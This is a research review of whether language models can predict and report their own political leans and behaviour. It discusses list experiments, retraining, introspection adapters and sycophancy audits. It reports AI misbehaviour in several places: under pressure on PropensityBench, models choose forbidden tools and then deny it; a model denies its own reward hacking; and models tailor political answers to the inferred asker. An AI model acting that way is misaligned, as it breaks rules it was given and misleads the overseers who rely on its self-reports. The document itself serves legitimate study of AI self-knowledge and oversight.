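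With the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. The frontier models' forecasts also fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, which suggests that any gain was mostly in predicting how AI assistants in general behave.

### Denial on PropensityBench

The pattern that most resembles the political case appeared in *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which gave models tasks that they could complete with either of two tools. The instructions warned against one tool and described the harm it would cause. The permitted tool kept returning errors while messages increased the pressure on the model with, for example, a deadline, a shortage of resources or a threat to the model itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 percent on the benchmark's measure of how often a model chooses the forbidden tool under pressure.

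When Blandfort and Pawar described these situations and asked the models how often "you" would use the forbidden tool, every entry answered zero in every condition. This was correct for three of the twelve entries, GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, which never used a forbidden tool in the ten test conditions. The other nine each used one at least once.

When asked about AI assistants in general, the models gave forecasts that varied by condition and had a correlation of 0.26 with their actual behavior. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.43 for this generic question and 0.06 for the question about "you". The size of this gap is uncertain, because each correlation used only ten conditions and the correlations in the earlier development data were closer, at 0.24 and 0.14. Forecasts from a description were too low by an average of 35 points for the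 generic question and 42 points for the question about "you". The models had some idea of which situations lead AI agents to break the rules, but greatly underestimated how often this happens.

The six smaller models also answered zero when the researchers asked about any of the six by name. If the denial covered only what a model knows about itself, it wouldn't extend to a competitor's product. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models are suppressing general knowledge about AI agents, which they express only when the question doesn't name or address a particular system.

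Unlike some other forecasters, Claude Sonnet 4 gave varied answers about each of the same six named models. But its answers were much alike for all six, with correlations as high as 0.82 between them, and those about a given model fit that model hardly better than they fit the other five.

A model that always answers zero about itself also gives researchers nothing to compare with its generic answers, so it could still have self-knowledge that the denial hides. Blandfort and Pawar made the model choose by describing two situations and asking in which one it was more likely to use the forbidden tool, so it couldn't deny both. The choices contained information, with correlations of 0.21 from descriptions and 0.32 from the exact items, but neither was higher than the score for the generic question with the same information. The comparison is imperfect because the question formats differ, but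 it gives no sign of extra self-knowledge behind the denial.

Even so, general knowledge is relevant to the individual. Someone who knows that most drivers speed and says "I never do" may be right, but they need a reason to think they are an exception. If a model has information that AI agents often break rules under pressure, it has some evidence about itself, and its answer of zero doesn't reflect that evidence. This supports the part of the suppressed-knowledge reading that says models have relevant information their first-person answers leave out, though that information doesn't seem to be privileged knowledge about themselves.

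The denial also became stronger when the question made the behavior sound worse. A small Gemini model's average forecast of its own reward hacking was 75 percent when the behavior was described plainly. The forecast fell to zero when the researchers explained that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points. A political equivalent might be the difference between asking a model whether it would support a tax rise and asking whether it would show a left-wing bias.

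### What a list experiment can uncover

Survey researchers have long had a similar problem with people who won't admit to unpopular views. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements, while the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to say which. The share who agree with the sensitive statement is

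share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it.

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.0, for example, about 40 percent agree with it.

Blandfort and Pawar adapted the list experiment to behavior. They gave six models lists of things an AI might do and asked each model how many it would do itself. If models understate their bad behavior only because they avoid admitting it openly, the rates inferred from these counts should track their actual behavior. Across four tests, including PropensityBench and a test of sycophancy, the correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10. The list experiment used about half of the study's model calls for forecasts, so a lack of data doesn't easily explain the result.

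The models' answers to the generic question had already shown that they had some information about PropensityBench. A list that got past their denial should have recovered at least that much. It didn't, so it probably failed to get past the denial, and its result is little evidence about whether the models were hiding anything else. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

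In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) had more success with a list experiment on moral and political statements. The harmless list contained two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Chupilkin ran each list 100 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.

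All three models' counts rose when the list included mass surveillance, and Claude's and Gemini's also rose for the other three topics. Asked directly, Claude approved of none of the four, while Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of surveillance. As a check, Chupilkin added the false statement that the Sun rises in the west. This didn't raise the counts, so the models weren't just giving higher numbers for longer lists.

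Chupilkin interprets the difference between the list and the direct answers as hidden approval, but some of it may have a simpler explanation. "Torture can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim that many philosophers would accept for some extreme case, and a model may judge it less strictly when counting statements than when answering yes or no about torture alone. An obviously false statement about the Sun wouldn't reveal this difference in strictness. Chupilkin also didn't test whether the hidden approval predicts what the models do.

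The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Chupilkin tested whether a list makes a model agree with more statements, while Blandfort and Pawar tested whether it reveals the situations in which the model misbehaves. A model could become more willing to admit things without getting better at telling which ones are true of it. Blandfort and Pawar saw this with some models when they asked in slang. On PropensityBench, one model, Llama 4 Maverick, stopped denying that it misbehaves, and its answers then had a correlation of 0.47 with its behavior. Other models either repeated the denial or gave answers that were only noise.

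Anonymity also may not help a language model. A person may hide an opinion from an interviewer but include it in a count because the count carries no personal risk. A model that has learned to associate "you" with a denial may make the same association when it counts. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people and models on another indirect method, in which respondents judge short fictional cases. It cautions against expecting such methods to reduce the bias toward socially acceptable answers in models as they do in people.

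### Applying the control to politics

None of the nine tests is a political questionnaire, and nobody appears to have asked a model matched questions about its own politics and those of AI assistants in general. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) comes closest to testing answers about "you". It compares where ChatGPT placed itself politically with where real people who gave the same answers to 16 questions, on subjects such as inequality, civil rights and the size of government, placed themselves. The placements differed significantly, so ChatGPT's description of its politics didn't match its answers the way people's descriptions match theirs. The study didn't ask ChatGPT to place AI assistants in general, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would have placed them more accurately.

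One problem with asking about the politics of AI assistants in general is that models can answer from what they have read. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular models agree most with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter guide, and that this tendency is strongest in larger models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in Andrew Hall's study of how users judge political replies. Such findings circulate widely in public debate, as *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* notes.

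A model trained on a few of these reports can guess "left of center" for almost any assistant and will usually be right. Grok's remark about its rivals in the Opper poll sounds like such recall. So if a model denies having a lean but correctly says that assistants lean left, it may just be repeating those reports.

Even when a question names a model, the model could predict the answer from what others have written, since journalists and researchers write about particular models too. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Grok as the only chatbot that had changed significantly with the politics of Washington, and reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer its political quizzes. A model could use this to predict Grok's answers or Gemini's refusals. However, The Decoder points out that Grok's answers are surprisingly left-leaning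 on many topics, so a model that predicted them from Elon Musk's politics would often be wrong.

Recall is also likely to be out of date, because the reports in a model's training text describe earlier models, perhaps including its own predecessors. If a developer has made the new version more balanced, a model that relies on these reports will forecast the old lean. A forecast that captures the change would be more interesting, unless the model has read the developer's description of it.

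Researchers could reduce the influence of recall by comparing the answers item by item. Suppose a model picks the left-wing option 90 percent of the time on a wealth tax and 40 percent on rent control, while other models average 85 and 80 percent. These numbers and the forecasts below are invented.

| | Wealth tax | Rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Model's actual rate | 90% | 40% |
| Other models' average rate | 85% | 80% |
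| Its forecast for AI assistants in general | 85% | 80% |
| Its forecast for "you", with self-knowledge | 88% | 50% |
| Its forecast for "you", with only a flattering shift | 70% | 65% |

If the model has self-knowledge, its forecast for "you" is 3 points above its generic forecast on the wealth tax and 30 points below it on rent control, which roughly matches how its behavior differs from that of the other assistants. If the forecast for "you" reflects only a flattering shift, it is 15 points below the generic forecast on both questions. The model has then described itself as more moderate than its competitors without identifying rent control as the question on which it actually differs.

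A shift toward the center seems likely in politics, because developers generally present balance as a virtue and train their models accordingly. Grok's description of itself as centrist would fit this, but it may also be accurate. In the *Washington Post*'s test, Grok gave only the right-leaning side almost as often as it gave only the left-leaning side.

A model might also avoid giving a graded answer about itself, as on PropensityBench, by saying on every question that it would take the left-wing side zero times out of 100. Researchers could then ask on which of two policies it would be more likely to choose the redistributive option, and ask the same about AI assistants in general. If the model singled out rent control as the exception when asked about itself but not when asked about AI assistants in general, it would have shown some knowledge of its own politics without admitting to a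 lean.

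## Whether self-prediction follows a lean that training has changed

A model can learn from its training text that AI assistants tend to lean left, but that text doesn't cover later changes to the model. Researchers can therefore train a model to answer differently, without describing the change to it, and check whether its self-predictions change too. If a left-leaning model were trained to pick the market-friendly option on most tax questions, predictions based on the reputation of AI assistants would still lean left and would therefore be wrong.

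Nobody appears to have run this test on political answers. The available experiments used material such as lists of countries and choices between condos.

### Retraining GPT-4o on Claude's answers

Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted its own answers better than another model could. They also tested whether its predictions would follow a change in its behavior. They took the version of GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round included no questions about what the model would say, and it also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the training set. The researchers then asked the model to predict its answers to those prompts and scored the cases where the answer had changed.

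After training changed GPT-4o's behavior, its forecasts of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. Its forecasts therefore changed along with its behavior, though at least 42.9 percent of them matched neither the new answer nor the old one. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

Binder and colleagues argue that an outsider would find the new answers hard to predict, because a different model trained on the same 1,000 examples would probably not change in the same way. Their experiment didn't include an outsider, but a political version would need one, because political changes are easier to guess. Anyone who knows that a model was trained on 1,000 right-wing answers can make a good guess at its next answer.

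The result fits self-simulation well. If a model predicts its answer by working it out internally, it uses the same network that produces the answer, so any change to that network affects both the prediction and the answer. The model doesn't need a stored record that it has changed.

### Describing preferences learned from examples

A user who asks about a model's politics wants a description of its general tendency rather than a forecast of one answer. Betley et al. (2025) tested whether models can give such descriptions in *Tell me about yourself*. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley et al. trained models on example choices that were consistently risk-seeking or consistently risk-averse. The examples never described the tendency, and the later conversations gave no hint of it, but the models could report it with significant accuracy. Like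 "left-leaning", "risk-seeking" summarizes a pattern across many choices.

A model could still do fairly well on such a question by guessing between two labels. Plunkett and colleagues made guessing harder by giving models preferences that were random and numerical. They invented 100 decisions, each made by a different character, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. The options in each decision differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. A character always chose the option with the higher score:

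score = Σ (weight of attribute × normalized value of attribute).

A simplified Macbeth might have only two weights, −80 for floor area and +40 for ceiling height. If condo A has values of 0.9 for floor area and 0.2 for ceiling height, it scores −72 + 8 = −64. If condo B has values of 0.3 and 0.6, it scores −24 + 24 = 0, so Macbeth chooses B, the smaller condo. Common sense would not help a model guess this choice, since most people prefer more space.

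The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them any weights. They then estimated the weights each model used from 5,000 new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
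| Reports after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for 50 characters, had them report on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. The highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

This training also helped with preferences that nobody had deliberately taught the models. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging for predicting political answers, because researchers did not install an assistant's usual lean either. But the models had to guess what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal, and an outsider could make much the same guess. Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the models with an outsider on this task.

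The task is also easier than a political one because the model reports its weights while imagining that it is a character such as Macbeth. Developers have no reason to train an assistant to deny that Macbeth has views on condos. A model might accurately report how much a fictional senator cares about taxes and immigration and still say that it has no political opinions of its own.

### Accurate reports can arrive late

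Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models of five sizes. All of them learned to make the characters' choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately. For reasons the researchers can't explain, the reports of the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

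Even in the largest model, after some adjustment of the training settings, accurate reports came much later than accurate choices:

| Point in training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Researchers who ran a political test only at step 1,000 would find a clear new lean that the model couldn't describe. They could mistake its temporary inability to report its preferences for a trained denial, so they should test a copy at several points in training. The delay may depend on the model, since Atkinson and colleagues did not see it in Gemma 4 31B, which also learned to report accurately.

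### Retrieval and causal bypassing

An accurate report does not have to come from observing the process it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) illustrates this with the risk experiment. Training a model to make risky choices may also store the fact "I am risk-seeking", separately from whatever makes it choose risky options. If the model then stopped being risk-seeking, it would still report that it was. The paper calls this causal bypassing, because the training produces the report without acting through the preference. Betley et al. had themselves raised the possibility that the choices and reports were "two different effects of the same training data".

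Singh and colleagues apply a similar objection to both kinds of experiment. In their strong sense, introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own internal representations. Simulating an answer could satisfy the first condition but not the second. The reports in Plunkett's experiment might come from stored self-knowledge rather than from the model monitoring its decision as it makes it. Plunkett and colleagues accept this and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

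Singh and colleagues also point out that accuracy alone can't show whether a model is monitoring itself. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold could be right nearly every time without monitoring anything in the sense they mean.

Direct evidence shows that ordinary training can produce causal bypassing, though the evidence concerns something much simpler than a preference. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activity of a single artificial neuron while reading a text. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value themselves, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that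 usually accompanied it.

The remedy was to also replace the value during training and reward the model for reporting the replacement. This made the reports depend much more on the neuron itself, and it helped most on unfamiliar text such as Bengali web pages. Political leans are harder to test this way because nobody can set a lean to an exact value as they can with a neuron.

Atkinson and colleagues instead looked inside the model for a shared cause of its choices and its reported preferences. They trained pairs of small add-ons called adapters to give Qwen3 32B a new character's preferences. One adapter in each pair was added to the version of the model that reported accurately, and the other to the version that did not. For each adapter, they estimated how much its parts contributed to making choices and how much they contributed to reporting preferences. The similarity between these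 two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate version and 0.08 for the inaccurate one, where 1 would mean the sets were identical.

They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect, which makes it less likely that their reports came from a completely separate stored fact. But the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't show how any one model produces its reports. It also can't show that a report comes from observing a choice as it is made, since a model could store a character's weights once and use them both to choose and to report.

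If a model predicts its answers by retrieving a stored fact such as "I lean right", that weakens the case for introspection more than it weakens the suppressed-knowledge reading of the no-opinion claim. The suppressed-knowledge reading depends on the model having this kind of information. A model that had stored the fact and still denied any lean would be contradicting information it had, even if it had never monitored its own reasoning.

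### Training can also change the behavior being reported

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four open models about their own behavior by training them on records of it. The records covered the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". A model that endorses seeking influence 70 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap differs a lot between models, so knowing how assistants typically behave doesn't help much in predicting a particular model's gap.

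The training improved self-prediction, but it also changed the gaps. The researchers therefore measured each model's behavior again afterwards. The first three columns below are correlations on 40 kinds of question left out of training, and the last is the size of the change in behavior:

| Model | Forecasts before training, compared with behavior then | Forecasts after training, compared with new behavior | Forecasts after training, compared with old behavior | Change in behavior |
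|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Qwen's forecasts matched its old behavior more closely than its new behavior. Llama changed most, and its forecasts matched its new behavior better, even though its training labels came from its old behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but that description seems to fit Qwen better. Tang and colleagues mention a result by Guo et al. similar to Llama's, in which models trained on reports of their original internal signals came to report their altered ones.

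In a political test, training a model on its own answers could shift its lean or make it refuse less often. If researchers scored its forecasts against answers they had collected before training, they could give it credit for memorizing its old answers or mark it wrong for correctly predicting a new one. They therefore need to collect the answers again after every round of training.

They should also recalculate the consensus baseline. On the discrimination test DiscrimEval, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41 after training. But the average behavior of other models also predicted Gemma's behavior better, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 might reflect self-knowledge. When the researchers gave Llama training similar to that in the 2024 experiment, all of its gain on DiscrimEval came from becoming more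 typical.

That training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting single answers from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation between its reports of its general tendencies and its behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. For a smaller Qwen model, accuracy rose from 34.2 to 70.2 percent, while the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.20. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a single answer in one pass through its network, so a prediction can draw on it, whereas no single pass represents a tendency across many situations.

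If that is right, a model could correctly predict its answers on taxes, rents and benefits without having the information that it leans left overall. The models in the experiments by Betley and Plunkett did report general tendencies, but their training consisted of many examples of those tendencies. An ordinary assistant's lean comes from a much more varied mix of text and ratings, so it may be harder for the model to summarize.

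### Adapters that report what training changed

Another approach is to train an adapter that makes altered models describe themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each trained to have a known behavior. It then trains one adapter that, when attached to a copy, makes the copy state the behavior it was trained to have, and tests the adapter on copies left out of that training. If this worked for politics, a researcher could attach the adapter to a new copy and ask it which way its politics had moved.

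A lean may also be a side effect of training for another purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such side effects on safety. They collected 213 publicly available models people had adapted for various tasks, and used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. Their adapters learned to report these shifts, and could do so to some extent for models and kinds of harm absent from their training.

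Such reports can also be confidently wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the earlier adapter method on seven implanted behaviors. It missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviors in their place. Their own method detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented reports, but it needs the model's training data.

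Even a reliable adapter would have the same limitation as a probe, because the model might be unable to use the information without the adapter. In that case, the model would not be hiding anything it could have reported when it gives its ordinary denial.

### Models with altered politics

Researchers have often changed models' politics. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes a left-wing version of GPT-3.5 trained on material from outlets such as *The Atlantic*, a right-wing version trained on outlets such as *National Review*, and a third meant to combine both perspectives. The right-wing version moved to the right on all four political tests reported for it. The aim was to change the models' answers, not to find out whether the models could predict them.

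*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) comes closest to the test described here. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on posts from Truth Social to move them right and on posts from left-leaning Reddit forums to move them left. In some versions of the training, a larger model rewrote the posts as clearer answers. The researchers then gave the altered models the Political Compass test and also asked them, "Tell me about your political ideology and explain the reason."

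One right-trained Mistral replied that it was a conservative who believed in the free market and the protection of the unborn. The left-trained one replied that it was a libertarian. If the second reply is typical, the left-trained model's self-description did not match its training very well, but these are only two published examples.

The right-wing reply is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the training data contained first-person statements of values, including an answer that recommends think tanks that "share my values" and names the Heritage Foundation. A model can learn from such sentences to call itself conservative without any access to how it answers policy questions. Agiza and colleagues also did not ask the models to predict their answers.

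### A test with politically altered copies

In a better political test, researchers would train several copies of one model only on answers to policy questions. One copy would learn left-wing answers, one right-wing answers, and one a mixture, such as left-wing answers on taxes and right-wing answers on immigration. Each answer would be just the letter of an option, and the order of the options would vary. The training examples would contain no explanations, party names or sentences beginning "I believe". The researchers would then compare the trained copies with an unaltered one.

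The researcher would then test the copies on topics left out of training. The effects of political training seem to spread to other topics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that training on left-coded material about the economy, or even about music, substantially moved models' answers on gun policy, family and sexual harassment. It used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. These questions could also help with the shortage of political items.

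Scoring would differ from the 2024 experiment because each item would have only two options. If the right-trained copy has changed its answer to an item, a wrong forecast must match the old answer. If the copy used to predict its answers to such items with 80 percent accuracy and its forecasts haven't changed, it would now be right only 20 percent of the time.

Suppose the right-trained copy has changed its answers to 60 of 200 new items. The results below are invented.

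| Source of the forecast | Correct on the 60 changed items |
|---|---|
| Right-trained copy, asked about itself | 42 (70%) |
| Unaltered copy, told nothing about the change | 12 (20%) |
| Unaltered copy, shown a sample of the right-wing training answers | 36 (60%) |

The gap between 42 and 12 would show that the right-trained copy's forecasts had followed its new lean, which general knowledge of AI assistants can't explain. But most of that gap disappears once the unaltered copy sees the training answers. If the right-trained copy alone was correct on 14 items and this informed outsider alone on 8, an exact paired test gives p = 0.29, so the result would be weak evidence for privileged access.

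The mixed copy would help show how the forecasts arise. A copy with a single stored label, such as "I am right-wing", could do well on the 60 changed items by forecasting a right-wing answer every time, but it would be wrong on the items where its own answers were still left-wing. For the mixed copy, no single label would work on both taxes and immigration, so accurate forecasts on both would require either more detailed stored information or some way of working out each answer.

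If the training used an adapter, the researcher could also switch off the parts of it that shift the copy's answers. If the answers returned to the left but the copy still forecast right-wing ones, its forecasts would probably come from stored information, as in the causal bypassing objection. If the forecasts also returned to the left, that would fit self-simulation, but the researcher might instead have removed the stored information along with the lean.

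Finally, the researcher would ask every copy whether it has political opinions. A right-trained copy might forecast its new answers accurately, say that AI assistants usually lean left, and still claim to have no opinions. This would be a clearer mismatch than any researchers have found so far, because a forecast based on what the copy had read about assistants would be wrong.

It still might not apply to an ordinary assistant, whose lean may have formed before or while its developers trained it to deny having opinions. In the altered copies, the new lean comes last, so the earlier training to deny opinions could not have suppressed information about it. To imitate the usual order more closely, the researcher could train the altered copies again on example replies that deny having opinions, check that their answers still lean the same way, and repeat the forecasts.

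## Whether there is a stable political position to predict

A self-prediction test works best if the model would give much the same answer each time. If a new wording or a different user changes the answer, a prediction can be right for one version of a question and wrong for another. This is a risk with political questions, since OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the *Washington Post*'s test and the most balanced in the Chalmers test.

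### Forced choices and open answers

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early criticism of political questionnaires for language models. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass test, and 10 of those studies used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four options. When they showed 10 models the options without insisting on a choice, five chose an option for at most one of the 62 statements. The most compliant model chose none for about a quarter of the statements.

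The researchers then read 100 of the answers in which the model didn't choose. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, usually with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But in 22 of the 100, it argued for only one side of the statement, so in at least 17 answers it said it could not express an opinion and still argued for only one side.

Some models chose an option more often when the prompt pressured them to. The strongest prompt told the model to pick one "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-3.5 usually complied with such prompts, while GPT-4 almost never did. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, the side it picks is poor evidence of its political values. This is a fair criticism of claims about the model's default behavior, but a forced choice can still show which way the model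 tends to go when a user insists.

Small changes of wording also changed GPT-3.5's answers. When asked how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one. When asked to "state your opinion", it scored −3.2 and −4.4. The gap between wordings was wider than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, although GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. On 23 of the 62 statements, it agreed under at least one wording and disagreed under another.

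Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement. This suggests that part of the difference comes from a habit of agreeing in one format or disagreeing in the other, not from politics. If a self-prediction test asked a model to forecast its essays but scored the forecasts against its multiple-choice answers, it would mark many correct forecasts as wrong.

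### Who seems to be asking

Those models date from 2023. In April 2026, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam tested six newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They used 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, a 25-question Pew quiz and the Political Compass. For the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, they checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They then asked the questions again with a sentence added before them, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

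| What the prompt said about the asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's share above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass, where the researchers scored answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of center there, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

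Törnberg and Schimmel think that language models usually lean left partly because they tailor their answers to an imagined academic. When the prompt didn't identify the asker and the models were told to describe who was likely asking, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models predict which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the option most favored by Democrats 75 percent of the time when the prompt gave no identity, 87 percent when the asker was progressive and 19 percent when the asker was conservative.

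There is strong evidence that models adapt to a stated identity, but weaker evidence that their left lean is an adaptation to the asker when the prompt doesn't identify one. A left-leaning model might predict that the asker wants a left-wing answer because it bases the prediction on its own answer, as the forecasters in Blandfort and Pawar's study did with exam results. The models also rated the likely asker's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The lean barely changed when the prompt described the asker as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, the retiree moved answers away from Democrats' by 0.03 on the researchers' distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly because they were adapting to academics, the retiree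 should have made more difference.

A model might also read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to give a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models committed to their positions should resist such an instruction. But the same correlation would appear if every model followed the instruction and ended up in about the same place, because those that started further left would have further to go. Their better evidence is a prompt that presented the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. This does not sound like an instruction, and it still moved answers to the right, though less.

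*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports similar results. All 13 models moved toward the politics they inferred from an identity label alone. Most also moved toward an opinion the user stated, but Kimi K2.5 moved away from it. The model most sensitive to identity was not the one most sensitive to opinions, so researchers can't infer one kind of sensitivity from the other.

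### Questionnaires and real referendums

A model's political lean on a questionnaire may also not show up in how it votes. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers to the Smartvote voter guide with those of 184 Swiss members of parliament. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. The comparison covers eight models because Gemini refused almost every time.

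On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left and least with the right. The correlation between a party's place from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referendums it averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with centrist or center-right parties. The correlation was higher on the referendums for all eight models (p = 0.008, the lowest value possible in this test with eight models). On average, the models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums.

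Barmettler's main explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that becomes reluctant to approve changes will agree less with the left even if it hasn't moved to the right. This fits Grok, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91 percent of the progressive ones and 94 percent of the conservative ones. It also fits Mistral, which voted yes on 8. The other six voted yes between 45 and 65 percent of the time, so reluctance to change explains their shift less well.

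The contrast between abstract principles and concrete policies is also less sharp than Barmettler suggests, because Smartvote's questions cover specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, unlike the short referendum summaries. The topics and answer options differed too, so it is hard to tell what caused the change.

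Barmettler found no sign that the models furthest left on the questionnaire also voted furthest left, which is the comparison most relevant to self-prediction. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), but with eight models, a rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.8 to +0.6, so there could be a fairly strong link in either direction. The models' questionnaire positions were also very similar, which left little variation to predict their votes from. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model's questionnaire score predicts its votes, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

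Some models' answers also varied with language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of the referendums, while Mistral did so on only 50 percent.

### Evidence that a lean is steady

Other evidence suggests that a lean can be very stable. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires ten times each. Differences between models accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the variation in scores, and the rest was random variation between runs. The researchers then gave seven models the same questionnaires with ten different wordings, based on those of Röttger and colleagues. On eight of the nine scales, differences between models accounted for at least 96 percent of the variation, and differences in wording for 2 percent or less. On the ninth, which measured attitudes to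 authority, differences between models accounted for 73 percent.

A high share can be misleading if one model differs greatly from the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about +3.0 on the Political Compass economic axis, while the other six averaged between −2.5 and −6.3. But when Grok is left out of the published figures, the share due to the model is still about 96 percent. The scores also moved little. GPT-4o mini's economic score had a standard deviation of only 0.12 across the ten wordings, so it seems much steadier than GPT-3.5 was in the 2024 study.

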